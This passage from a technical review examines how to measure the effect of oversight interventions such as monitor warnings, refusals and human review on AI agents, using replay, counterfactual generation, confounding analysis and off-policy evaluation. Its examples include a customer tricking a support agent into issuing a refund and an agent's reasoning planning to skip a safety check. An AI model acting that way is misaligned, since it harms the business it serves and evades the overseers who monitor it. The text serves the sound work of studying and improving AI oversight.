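### Five ways to change an episode

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes an episode as a *structural causal model*, a set of rules that each produce one variable from earlier variables and chance. The AI model draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on its context, and the environment returns a result. A scoring rule then turns the finished episode into an outcome.

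The researcher overrides one of these rules at a chosen step and leaves the others alone. Shah's software offers five operations:

- Redraw the action from the same model.
- Force a particular action.
- Replace a tool's result.
- Edit the context.
- Swap in a different model from that step onwards.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search tool returned, then replays the episode from that point to find out how much the agent depended on that document.

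A researcher can add a warning to a replay by editing the agent's context. To add a refusal, the researcher must replace the tool's result with a refusal message and also prevent the tool from running. If the call deleted a file and the researcher changes only the message, the agent reads that the deletion was blocked although the file is gone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such a mismatch between the agent's history and the state of the world may never occur in a real episode. To estimate the full effect of an event that changed the world, the researcher has to restore a state from before the event.

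Redrawing an action changes only the random draw, and Shah uses it to find the step at which an episode went wrong. Suppose a customer's message tricks a support agent into issuing a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and calls the refund tool. In this invented example, the agent decides to refund 40% of the time and always carries out that decision. Redrawing the decision lowers the refund rate from 100% in the logged run to 40%. Redrawing the harmless lookup also lowers it to 40%, because the agent then decides again. Redrawing the tool call changes nothing. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference, which here is the decision.

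That may not be the best step for an overseer to act on. Refusing the tool call would have stopped the refund, even though redrawing it would not have.

Redrawing one step at a time also gives confusing results when two steps cause a failure together. In one of Shah's synthetic tests, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, each with a probability of 30%. Starting from a bad run, redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the bad rate falls from 100% to 9%. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 30%. These reductions add up to 161 percentage points, but the total reduction to explain is only 91. The *Shapley value*, which averages a step's contribution over every combination of other steps held fixed or redrawn, splits the 91 points equally between the two steps. Shah's estimates were 44 and 45 points. The test shows that the method works when its model of an episode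 is right, but Shah did not validate it on real agents with known causes of failure.

### How many continuations are enough?

In a case from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a coding agent read a test file early on and later fixed the bug. When it opened the documentation instead in a replay, it failed. The paper uses such differences as a training signal, but warns that one pair of random continuations does not establish what an action caused. The agent might also have failed in a second run after reading the test file. *RippleCP* (2026), which measures the value of saving checkpoints, also found that differences between single pairs could change sign, and repeated the unstable comparisons.

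If a warning lowers the rate of unsafe endings at one saved point from 60% to 40%, a researcher needs about 95 continuations with the warning and 95 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With eight of each, the margin of error on the estimated difference is nearly 50 percentage points.

Some methods use far fewer reruns. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries three corrections of each step in a failed episode and counts the step as a cause of the failure if any of them leads to success. If an agent would succeed in 20% of reruns whatever happened at that step, this rule would wrongly count the step as a cause 49% of the time. The software also reruns the episode only when there is something to execute, such as code. On three of the four benchmarks, a model predicted the outcome instead, and those benchmarks accounted for 354 of the 555 successful repairs.

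Sharing random numbers between runs can reduce the number of runs needed. A language model can choose each token (a word or part of a word) by adding a random number to every candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records these numbers, changes the model's input and regenerates the text with the same numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares two models using the same random numbers for both.

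Suppose a warning lowers the unsafe rate from 40% to 30%. If the two runs in each pair use separate random numbers, the difference between their outcomes has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.45. In the best case, with shared random numbers, the warning would never turn a safe run into an unsafe one. The outcomes would then differ in only 10% of pairs, and the variance would be 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09, so the researcher would need a fifth as many pairs for the same precision.

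The savings will probably be smaller for agents, because their runs soon diverge and the same random numbers then apply to different text. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes replays in which a web agent could not repeat its original action. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs. Shah leaves shared random numbers for future work because runs diverge. Companies that host models also may not offer the necessary control. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls gave matching answers.

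### The average effect and the effect in one run

Even unlimited replays from a saved point may not reveal whether a warning would have changed one particular run. Suppose 60% of continuations end unsafely without the warning and 40% with it, an average effect of 20 percentage points. If a run ended unsafely without the warning, the chance that the warning would have made it end safely could be anywhere from a third to 100%, because the two rates don't determine how often the warning would make an otherwise safe run unsafe.

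Estimating what would have happened in a particular run requires holding its randomness fixed as well as its history. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) does this for text. In its example, a model chose token A when A had a probability of 60% and B had 40%. If a change to the input had raised A's probability to 70%, the method implies that the model would certainly have chosen A again, whereas a new draw would produce B 30% of the time. The average effect doesn't depend on how random numbers are turned into tokens, but this certainty does, because another mechanism with the same probabilities could give a different answer.

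The distinction disappears if nothing in the replay is random. Xiao and colleagues had an agent always choose the most likely token while it did simulated household tasks. A quarter of the way through, they showed it either the correct observation or one that was two actions out of date. They then ran it with and without a "refresh", an extra action that observes the surroundings again. Across 106 tasks, an immediate refresh after a correct observation turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. After an outdated observation, it turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, a net gain of 6.6 points with a 95% interval that includes zero (−2.8 to 16.0).

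In a further test, a later refresh rescued 10 tasks, and 8 of those were also rescued when the agent performed the refresh but never saw the new observation. So a rescue doesn't show that the information in an intervention helped. A replay study of warnings should therefore include an interruption with neutral text.

### Looking for the step that mattered

He and colleagues tried to measure the contribution of individual steps in real coding episodes. Their estimator relies on the agent's own randomness. Given the same history, an agent may search for a function in one run and open a file in another, and chance alone decides which. Comparing the outcomes is then like comparing the two arms of a trial. This requires three assumptions:

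- The log determines everything the agent reads before it acts.
- The randomness in the agent's choices is unrelated to the difficulty of the task and to other sources of chance.
- The same action in the same environment gives the same result.

The last assumption was checked by executing 100 actions three more times each, and the results always matched. Where the agent nearly always chose the same action, its own choices could not be compared, so the method forced a different action and actually executed it.

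The value of a saved point is the average outcome of its continuations, and the contribution of a stretch of the episode is the change in value from its start to its end. These contributions add up to the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome expected at the start. In 38 tasks, He and colleagues used 190 saved points and estimated each value from eight continuations. The outcome was the share of relevant files that the agent found.

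The study took 1,901 continuations and 12.7 hours. Only 5.3% of the estimated effects were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce if no step mattered, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing. At half the points, every continuation had the same score. The task explained much of the remaining variation between continuations, while the position of the step and the type of tool explained almost none.

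Single-step effects may still exist, but they were too weak to locate with eight continuations per point, which were enough to detect only large effects. The study also compared ordinary actions by the agent, such as one search with another, and a refusal or a warning may have a larger effect.

Averaging over many saved points makes smaller effects detectable. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, restored an agent at 590 points where a program had summarised its context, and let it continue with either the fuller context or the summary. They ran only three to five continuations of each kind per point, 4,640 in total. At the first step, the summary led to about 11 more failed actions per 100 continuations. Such an average is enough to decide whether summaries need improving, but not to identify the points where they did damage.

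### Altered turns and injected errors

An agent's earlier messages stay in its context, so an overseer might help by removing a bad one. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in conversations where a user reveals a task bit by bit. It replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and generated the final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by 2.7 points out of 100 (95% interval 1.3 to 4.1). The score rose by 22.3 points on function-calling tasks but fell by 13.3 on programming tasks. Among tasks scored as pass or fail, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

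Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the score. That figure overstates the effect of the replacements, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and some would have improved on a second attempt even without a replacement. In a control with 40 conversations, they regenerated the later replies both with and without the replacement. Replacing a reply raised the score by 8.5 points on average (2.7 to 15.4), improving 57 of the 219 replays and making 35 worse. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had an effect in the same direction all three times, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

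Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, studied how an error spreads by putting a false statement into the third turn of 15-turn conversations with a model that keeps a long-term memory. They varied whether the error could enter the memory and whether it could influence the simulated user's next question. When it could do both, the error appeared in one model's next answer 58 percentage points more often than in the clean version, and 4 points more often after twelve turns.

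They also repaired conversations three turns after the error. Correcting the dialogue removed 27.5% of the error's remaining effect on answers to direct questions about the false fact, correcting the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. An overseer who tells an agent about an error but leaves it in the agent's memory may therefore prevent only a small part of the damage.

### What a saved point can leave out

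Replay works only if the restored state is complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 states in an environment whose tools fail at random. They restored five copies of each state, and the five always behaved the same way. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include the random number generator's position, so the copies restarted the generator from the beginning. Saving the position made the copies match the original run in all 24 states.

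None of these differences changed the final score, and they matter less for an average than for a single run. But an analyst who counted the five copies as independent continuations would be overconfident, since all five had the same tool failures. Comparing the restored copies only with one another would not reveal the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing unedited replays with the live run, and found that none of the replay methods they reviewed reported this comparison.

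The checkpoints in *RippleCP* contain files and messages but not running processes or open tool sessions, which are easy to overlook. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) instead rebuilds a state by executing the recorded tool calls again in order. This would be dangerous if one of those calls had sent an email or a payment, because the replay would send it again.

Outside services and people can't be rewound. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses mock versions instead. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) notes that researchers can usually branch a physical system only after building a digital representation of it, so the result depends on how accurate that representation is.

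Recorded user messages are a less obvious problem. Suppose an agent proposed a refund and the customer replied, "Yes, go ahead." If a replay replaces the proposal with a question about which order the customer means, the recorded reply no longer makes sense. Li and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the user's messages fixed leaves out any effect that works by changing what the user writes. For a clarifying question, that could be most of the effect. A simulated user, like the one in *When Errors Become Memories*, can respond to the change, but real customers may respond differently.

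### Points that another policy would reach

An effect measured perfectly at one set of saved points may not apply under a new oversight policy. In the two-warning example, the second warning lowers the risk of an unsafe ending by 20 percentage points in risky contexts and by 10 in calm ones. If a researcher saves points from episodes without a first warning, 60% of the saved points are in risky contexts and the average effect is 16 percentage points. Under a policy that always gives the first warning, only 20% are in risky contexts and the average effect is 12 percentage points.

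With two recorded contexts, the researcher can reweight the results, but with real agents the new policy may lead to histories that the old episodes never contained, such as a long exchange after a refusal. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools and skills, lists estimating a policy's effect from the value of individual states as an open problem.

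The researcher could save points from episodes run under the new policy. But comparing those episodes with a randomly assigned control group would already give the policy gain, so replay would mainly help explain where the gain comes from.

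## Does the log record everything that led to the intervention?

In a trial or a replay, the researcher decides which runs get the intervention. An analyst using ordinary logs has to assume sequential exchangeability instead, and researchers disagree about how safe that assumption is. Namkoong, Keramati et al. (*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, 2020) call it "almost always violated" when nobody knows the rule behind the logged decisions. He et al. argue that it holds automatically for AI agents.

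### The case for trusting the log

He and colleagues make their argument about an agent's own actions, but it applies equally to an automated monitor. A doctor may react to how a patient looks without writing it down, whereas a monitor applies a definite rule to a specific text, possibly with some random sampling. If the log contains that text, only the sampling determines which episodes with the same history get an intervention. The sampling should be unrelated to how hard the task is or what the agent will do later, so the intervention is effectively randomised even though nobody planned an experiment.

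In epidemiology, the main difficulty is showing that the records contain everything the doctor reacted to, while natural variation in treatment usually provides a comparison. He and colleagues think agents pose the opposite problem, since their records are complete but may offer no comparison. A monitor with no random sampling is the extreme case, because it always responds to the same history in the same way.

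The argument doesn't require access to the agent's internal state. In the diagram for two decision points, the hidden disposition U affects the context L and the outcome Y, but has no arrow to the refusal A₂. Apart from the refusal's own effect, U can link A₂ to Y only along the path A₂ ← L ← U → Y, and comparing episodes with the same L blocks that path. Suppose 200 reckless and 100 careful agents make proposals that look equally risky, and the monitor refuses 80% of them. Because the monitor can't distinguish the two types of agent, it refuses proposals from 160 reckless and 80 careful ones. Two thirds of the agents are then reckless in both the refused and the unrefused group, so the comparison is fair.

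The path A₁ → L ← U → Y could bias the estimated effect of the earlier warning A₁, but it opens only if the analyst holds L fixed when measuring that effect. The g-methods don't do that, so U doesn't bias this estimate either. Sawarni and colleagues draw the same kind of diagram, with a hidden agent state, but they assign the intervention by coin toss, so no arrow runs from that state to the intervention. Without coin tosses, ruling out that arrow depends on whether the log records everything that led to the intervention.

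### When the overseer knows more than the log

Namkoong and colleagues point out that even automated systems at technology companies use information that nobody logs, so automating oversight doesn't guarantee a complete log. The missing information can bias the estimated effect of an intervention. The intervention looks worse than it is if danger that the log doesn't record makes the overseer more likely to intervene, and better than it is if that danger makes the overseer less likely to.

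A human reviewer with inside knowledge usually causes the first kind of error. If a colleague has told the reviewer that a database is live, the reviewer refuses more calls in the episodes where a mistake would do the most damage, so refusals look less useful than they are. Namkoong and colleagues also give a medical example of the opposite error. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, so patients who are already worse off get antibiotics later, and early antibiotics look more effective than they are.

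One fix is to limit the reviewer to information in the log, though that may make the reviewer worse at the job. Another is to have the reviewer enter a recommendation, which a program then follows with, say, 90% probability. The final decision then depends only on the recommendation and a random number, and the program can record both, so the analyst doesn't need to know what the colleague said.

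A monitor may also read reasoning that the log doesn't keep. In Codex, a monitor run by the provider could read the full reasoning, while the user's log has only a readable summary. If the reasoning includes a plan to skip a safety check, the monitor is more likely to refuse and the agent is more likely to do something unsafe later, so refusals again look less useful than they are. Saving the reasoning would fix this. If that isn't possible, saving the monitor's score is enough, as long as the reasoning affects the decision only through the score. If the monitor decides at random, the log can instead store the exact probability it used, which makes inverse probability weighting valid even if the analyst never sees the reasoning.

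Shortened context can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose a summary drops the user's instruction not to touch the live database, and both the agent and the monitor read only the summary from then on. The agent becomes more dangerous, and the monitor becomes less likely to object. If the log contains the original conversation but not the summary, the analyst can't distinguish these episodes from ones in which the summary kept the instruction, and refusals look more useful than they are. The bias reverses if the monitor read the whole conversation and the log kept only the summary.

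He and colleagues stress that no reweighting can repair this, because the weights would have to depend on text that is missing from the log. The log should contain the exact text that the agent and the monitor each read at every decision. He and colleagues point out that a program decides when to shorten the context, so a researcher could randomise that decision and measure its effect. They prepared for such an experiment but didn't run it, because none of their episodes triggered shortening.

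Finally, a company may change the agent or the monitor without recording it. Zhao and colleagues warn that a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name. Suppose a safer agent and a stricter monitor arrive in the same week, and refusals have no effect at all:

| Period | Risky calls refused | Unsafe endings, refused or not |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20% | 60% |
| After the change | 80% | 30% |

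If both periods have the same number of risky calls, 36% of refused calls and 54% of unrefused ones lead to an unsafe ending. An analyst who pools the periods would conclude that refusals reduce unsafe endings by 18 percentage points, when they have no effect. If the new agent were more reckless, refusals would look harmful. If only the agent had changed, the comparison would be unbiased, but its result would be an average over the two agents and might not be accurate for either. The fix is to log the version of every model, prompt and tool with each decision. Rescoring a fixed set of old inputs every day would also catch many unannounced changes to the monitor.

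### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

An analyst who can't fill the gaps in the log can use *sensitivity analysis* to find how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) traces the method to a 1959 study that showed unobserved confounders could not explain away the effect of smoking on cancer.

In the risky contexts of the two-warning example, 40% of the episodes with a second warning ended unsafely (128 of 320), compared with 60% of those without one (48 of 80). Could the second warning have had no effect despite this difference?

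Suppose a hidden cause fixed the outcome of each of these 400 episodes, so that 176 would end unsafely and 224 safely whatever the overseer did. The log would look exactly as it does if the overseer had given warnings in 128 of the 176 unsafe episodes (73%) and 192 of the 224 safe ones (86%). This fairly small difference in warning rates would be enough to explain the finding only because the hidden cause determines the outcome completely, which few real ones would. If the hidden cause only raised the risk of an unsafe ending from 30% to 70%, the overseer would have to give warnings in 92% of the lower-risk episodes and 57% of the higher-risk ones to produce the same log.

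Both explanations also work only if the overseer intervenes less when the danger is greater. A bad summary could cause that. A reviewer with inside knowledge would more likely intervene more when the danger is greater, and in that case the true benefit is larger than 20 points.

The *marginal sensitivity model* expresses the strength of a hidden cause as a single number, the largest factor by which it could multiply or divide the odds of an intervention given the recorded history. In risky contexts, the recorded odds of a warning are 4 to 1. The table gives the full range of effects compatible with the log:

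| Largest factor | Change in unsafe endings from the warning (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cause) | −20 |
| 1.2 | −27 to −12 |
| 1.5 | −33 to 0 |
| 2 | −40 to +10 |

The doomed episodes correspond to a factor of 1.5, because warning rates of 73% and 86% are odds of about 2.7 to 1 and 6 to 1.

The calculation can't show which factor is realistic. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) suggests asking subject experts for a plausible range before analysing the data, which also prevents the analyst from choosing a range that preserves the finding. For agent logs, the experts would be the people who built the monitor or work as reviewers. *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (2022) includes a model in which only a fraction of cases have unmeasured confounding. This seems to suit a log in which a program makes most decisions and a human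 makes a few.

### Hidden causes over many decisions

Estimates from longer episodes are much more sensitive to unrecorded causes. Inverse probability weighting multiplies one term per decision, so if a hidden cause makes each term 10% too large, the weight after twenty decisions is 6.7 times too large. Namkoong and colleagues show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, even when the confounding at each one is small.

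The bounds are much more informative if the hidden cause is assumed to affect only one decision. In the sepsis example, doctors use unrecorded information when they first decide on antibiotics, then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. The equivalent for agents would be an episode in which a person approves the plan at the start and leaves the rest to an automated monitor with a complete log.

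*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* assumes that a hidden cause may affect a treatment and the next recorded state but has no direct effect after that. It does not limit how strong the hidden cause is. The method calculates bounds by working backwards from the outcome and taking the best or worst case at each step. If there is no hidden cause and the data cover the policy, the result is the g-formula.

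In the paper's example with hypothetical HIV data, a hidden cause may affect only the first treatment decision and the viral load at the next visit. Half of the patients got the first treatment, and 30.4% of all patients got it and then had a high viral load. Nobody knows what the other half's viral load would have been with treatment, so if everyone had been treated, the share with a high viral load could be anywhere from 30.4% to 80.4%. With treatment at both visits, the average CD4 count is 162.83 after a high viral load and 130.18 after a low one. So if everyone were treated at both visits, the average CD4 count would be between 140.1 and 156.4. None of the other three fixed treatment sequences can have an average above 134.9, however strong the hidden cause is.

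This method would suit a brief problem, such as an outage that only the reviewer knew about, as long as the log recorded its consequences, but not an unlogged model version that affects the whole episode. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) allows lasting hidden causes, but the analyst has to assume a limit on their strength in each period.

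### Checking for a hidden cause

A *negative control* is a comparison that should show no effect, so if it shows one, something is wrong with the analysis. Zhao and colleagues' unannounced gate served as a negative control. The number of episodes it stopped was compatible with the prediction from the logs, so the mismatch for the announced gate probably wasn't caused by a flaw in the prediction method.

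A silent monitor provides a similar check on confounding. Nobody acts on its flags, so they can't affect the outcome. Among episodes with the same recorded history, flagged and unflagged ones should end unsafely at the same rate. If the flagged ones do worse, the monitor probably reacted to something missing from the log, or the analyst adjusted poorly for the history. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because a small sample could miss a real difference.

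### Simulated users who change with the question

Simulated users pose a problem that randomizing the intervention and keeping a complete log don't solve. In Sawarni and colleagues' experiments, a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, played the customers. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that changing what such a model reads can also change the kind of person it plays.

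Suppose the prompt describes the user only as a 30-year-old man. If a health coach asks him technical questions about training, the model may continue as a serious athlete. If the coach talks about exercise in general terms, the model may play someone less active. A real man's fitness wouldn't depend on which coach he happened to get. In the simulation it does, so the two groups start with identical descriptions but end up containing different people. Lin and colleagues call this *user drift*, and show that

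estimated effect = true effect + bias from drift.

The bias is the difference in average outcome there would be between the two groups' users if both groups received the same treatment. It can be positive or negative, and running more episodes doesn't remove it.

They tested six models in three settings. In one, simulated people answered a survey question about illegal immigration after reading one of two leading statements. In the other two, the simulated people talked to an agent that was either positive or negative about a book or a film. As negative controls, the researchers asked about traits that the conversation shouldn't change, such as race, citizenship and political party. They measured drift as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' answer shares. For example, if a question has only two possible answers, and 30% of one group and 45% of the other call themselves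 conservative, the drift is 0.15.

Lin and colleagues found substantial drift in all three settings, but the amount varied a lot between models. For films, the two models they expected to be worst at inferring a character from context drifted very little. Some of the controls are imperfect. A leading statement could shift a real person's stated priorities on terrorism or gun violence, so differences in those answers are weaker evidence than differences in race. Chance alone also makes this measure of drift greater than zero in a finite sample.

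Their remedy is to make the description more specific:

1. Run both versions of the conversation and ask the simulated users in each about further traits.
2. Pick one set of answers at random from the two groups combined.
3. Add those answers to the description that both groups start with.
4. Repeat until the negative controls differ little between the groups.

In the survey, this reduced drift for most models, and the estimated effects settled after a few rounds. It worked less consistently in conversations, and hardly at all for one model. Adding region, income, education and marital status as traits sometimes increased drift at first, while questions closely related to the topic tended to reduce it.

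Clarifying questions are especially exposed to this problem because they go straight to the simulated customer. If a reviewer asks which of two orders to cancel, the model might play an organised customer who knows the order number, making review look more useful than it is. "Are you sure?" might produce a hesitant customer who abandons the task, making review look less useful. Sawarni and colleagues' coin tosses still give a sound estimate of how review affects their simulated store, but real customers might respond differently. The resulting error is probably limited because the outcome is task success rather than how the customer feels. Their direct runs of nine review policies can't show whether the results apply to real customers, because those runs also used a simulated customer.

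A researcher testing clarifying questions should therefore fix in advance everything a question might bring out, such as which order the simulated customer means, whether they know its number and how patient they are. After each episode, the researcher can use separate copies of the conversation to ask the customer about traits that the reviewer's question couldn't have changed, such as how long they have been a customer. If the answers differ between the groups, the customer's description needs more detail. Even a stable simulated customer may not behave like a real one, so a small trial with real people is still worthwhile before deployment.

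## Do the data cover the policy, and can a text history be summarised?

A log that records everything the overseer read may still lack the comparison an analyst needs. The more the analyst knows about each decision, the better they can predict whether the overseer intervened, and if they can predict this perfectly, there are no similar cases with and without intervention to compare. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) describes the general tradeoff, in which adding covariates makes it more plausible that no common cause is missing but less plausible that similar cases received different treatments.

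### What a threshold hides

If a monitor scores every proposed call from 0 to 1 and always warns the agent when the score is above 0.8, the company's logs will contain no examples of what an agent does after a call scores 0.9 and gets no warning, no matter how many episodes it logs.

A regression will still produce an estimate above the threshold. If 10% of unwarned calls lead to an unsafe ending at a score of 0.5 and 25% do at 0.8, a straight line reaches 35% at a score of 1. A curve that steepens could pass through the same two points and reach 60%, and the analyst can't tell from the log which is right. Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022) note in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* that regression needs weaker coverage than weighting, because a linear model needs variation only in the features it uses. This helps if the model is right, but the analyst can't check that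 above the threshold.

Less rigid monitors have a milder form of the same problem. Many statistical guarantees require every propensity to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. *Overlap in Observational Studies* shows that, in several cases, this requirement forces the difference between the treated and untreated groups' means, averaged across covariates, towards zero as the number of covariates grows. With hundreds of transcript features, warned and unwarned calls would then have to look nearly alike on average, but a good monitor warns about calls that look different from the others.

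A coin toss guarantees positivity at each decision, however long the history is, because the program sets the probability. But when episodes involve many decisions, the data can contain almost none that follow the policy of interest throughout.

### Two matching episodes out of 2,280

With fair coins, the chance that an episode matches a fixed policy at all of T decision points is 1 in 2 to the power T. These are the expected numbers for an experiment the size of the retail one:

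| Decision points | Share that match | Matching episodes out of 2,280 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1,140 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 285 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 71 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.002 |

With ten decision points, inverse probability weighting gives each matching episode a weight of 1,024. Suppose 20% of episodes would end unsafely under the policy. In about 64% of such experiments, no matching episode would end unsafely, and the estimate would be 0%. One unsafe match would make the estimate 45%, and two would make it 90%. The estimates average 20% across repeated experiments, so the method is unbiased, but its standard error is 30 percentage points.

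If p is the unsafe rate, T the number of decision points and n the number of episodes, the variance of the estimate is (2^T × p − p²) / n, so each extra decision point roughly doubles it. With ten decision points, getting 100 episodes that match the policy would take about 100,000 randomised ones, whereas a trial of the policy itself would need only 100 episodes in the policy group.

Randomising interventions with unequal odds can produce more episodes that match some policies. If the program has a 10% chance of intervening at each decision point, about 35% of ten-decision episodes will have no interventions, so about 795 of the 2,280 episodes would match a policy of never intervening. But only one episode in ten billion would match a policy of always intervening.

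Analysts often report an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted episodes that would give the same precision. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that a high value doesn't guarantee good coverage of the episodes the new policy would most often produce. Suppose the threshold monitor gave no warning in 900 of 1,000 logged episodes. An analyst evaluating a policy of never warning would give each of those 900 a weight of 1 and report an effective sample size of 900, even though none of them contains a call that scored above 0.8.

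Coverage is much worse when the agent itself changes. An overseer usually chooses between a few options, but an agent's actions are free text, so the old agent may have had almost no chance of producing what the new one writes. Gonuguntla adds that multiplying the probability ratios over 50 steps collapses the effective sample size. The simulator in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* avoids these ratios, but its training ties the simulated observations to the logged data, so it is unlikely to be reliable in situations missing from the log.

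### Getting more from the same episodes

In computer science, *off-policy evaluation* means estimating how one policy would perform from data gathered under another. Its methods reduce the variance of weighting, but each has a drawback.

An analyst can weight each outcome using only the decisions that came before it. If an unsafe action occurs after the third decision, later interventions couldn't have affected it, so the episode needs a weight of 8 instead of 1,024. In the ten-decision example, this cuts the standard error from 30 points to 13 if the first unsafe action is equally likely to follow any of the decisions. The log must record when the unsafe action occurred, and the method doesn't help with outcomes scored only at the end, such as task success.

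Another option is to cap large weights, which reduces variance but introduces bias. In the two-warning example, risky episodes without warnings had a weight of 10 and calm ones 2.5. A cap of 5 changes the estimated risk of never warning from the correct 44% to 37%, even after dividing by the total weight, because it reduces the influence of the risky episodes, which were already underrepresented. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) capped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. It evaluated each turn separately and didn't claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations.

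Doubly robust estimates use an outcome model to remove some of the noise. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended them to sequences of decisions and proved how far they can go. If the analyst makes no assumptions about which parts of the history matter, the variance of any unbiased estimate from one episode is at least

Σ E[ρ²ₜ₋₁ × Var(Vₜ)],

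where ρₜ₋₁ is the product of the weights before step t, and Var(Vₜ) is how much the expected outcome varies with what happens at that step. A perfect outcome model reaches this limit but can't beat it. Suppose each step in the ten-decision example settles an equal share of the uncertainty about the outcome. Even a perfect model then leaves a standard error of about 11 points.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, accept some bias by mixing a model's predictions with weighted estimates. The mixture performed best overall in their simulations, but an analyst with few matching episodes must rely heavily on the model.

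Estimates improve most when the analyst can assume that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. The analyst can then weight by how often each state occurs under the policy relative to the data, instead of multiplying weights over all earlier decisions. Suppose that at the tenth decision, 60% of contexts would be risky under a policy of never warning, compared with 40% in the randomised data. An unwarned risky episode then needs a weight of only (0.6 / 0.4) × 2 = 3. Uehara and colleagues show that the best achievable error can grow polynomially with the number of decisions under this *Markov* assumption, but generally grows exponentially without it.

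Language model agents don't fit this assumption well, because earlier warnings usually stay in the text they read. The analyst could define the state as the whole history, but then the weights become the same large products as before. The assumption therefore helps only if a short summary of the history contains everything that matters.

### Asking about a different policy

Some policies are easier to evaluate because they stay close to what the overseer already did. *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (2017) proposes multiplying the odds of treatment by a chosen number δ. If the overseer intervened with probability π, the new probability is

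q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π).

With δ = 1.5, a 1% chance becomes about 1.5%, and a 50% chance becomes 60%. Assuming ten decision points, the 2,280 randomised episodes carry about as much information on this second policy as 1,540 new episodes run under it. With fifty decision points, they would still be equivalent to about 320. *Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints* (Kim, Kennedy and Naimi, 2019) proves near-exponential gains in precision over fixed policies as the number of decisions grows.

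These policies need no positivity assumption, because a probability of 0 or 1 stays the same whatever δ is. *Incremental causal effects* (2021) presents this as an advantage, but it also means that the method can't estimate the effect of moving a hard threshold. The method can help a company decide whether its reviewers should check somewhat more calls, but not whether to have reviewers at all. The 2017 paper acknowledges that incremental effects are often more descriptive than prescriptive.

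A company that wants to move a threshold can randomise warnings near it. For example, the monitor could always warn above 0.9, never warn below 0.7, and warn at random half the time in between. If one call in ten falls in that band, about 60% of ten-decision episodes (1,365 of 2,280) will have the same warnings that any given threshold within the band would have produced. Even without randomisation, the analyst can compare calls just above and just below a threshold of 0.8, a method called *regression discontinuity*. Neither method measures the effect of warnings on calls that score 0.95, but the company can rerun those cases without a warning if it can restore its sandbox.

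### Blip models and the features they use

When there are too few matching episodes, an analyst can instead use a structural nested model, under the assumption that an intervention has similar effects in similar histories. Every episode then helps estimate those effects. The analyst therefore has to decide which histories count as similar.

Sawarni and colleagues chose the features by hand. Their effect model for the retail agent has 24 inputs:

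- a constant
- 16 inputs for the tools in the current proposal
- whether an earlier call returned an error
- whether an earlier review changed a proposal
- whether the agent has used a proposed tool before
- whether a product or catalogue lookup has succeeded
- whether an order lookup has succeeded
- whether the proposal contains a write and follows an error
- whether the proposal contains a write and follows a confirmation by the customer

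Each of the four phases has its own coefficients, so the model describes the effect of review with at most 96 numbers.

Some of these features are crude. For example, a customer counts as having confirmed if any earlier message contains "yes", "confirm", "go ahead" or "proceed", so the rule wrongly counts "No, don't proceed" as a confirmation and misses "Sure, do it".

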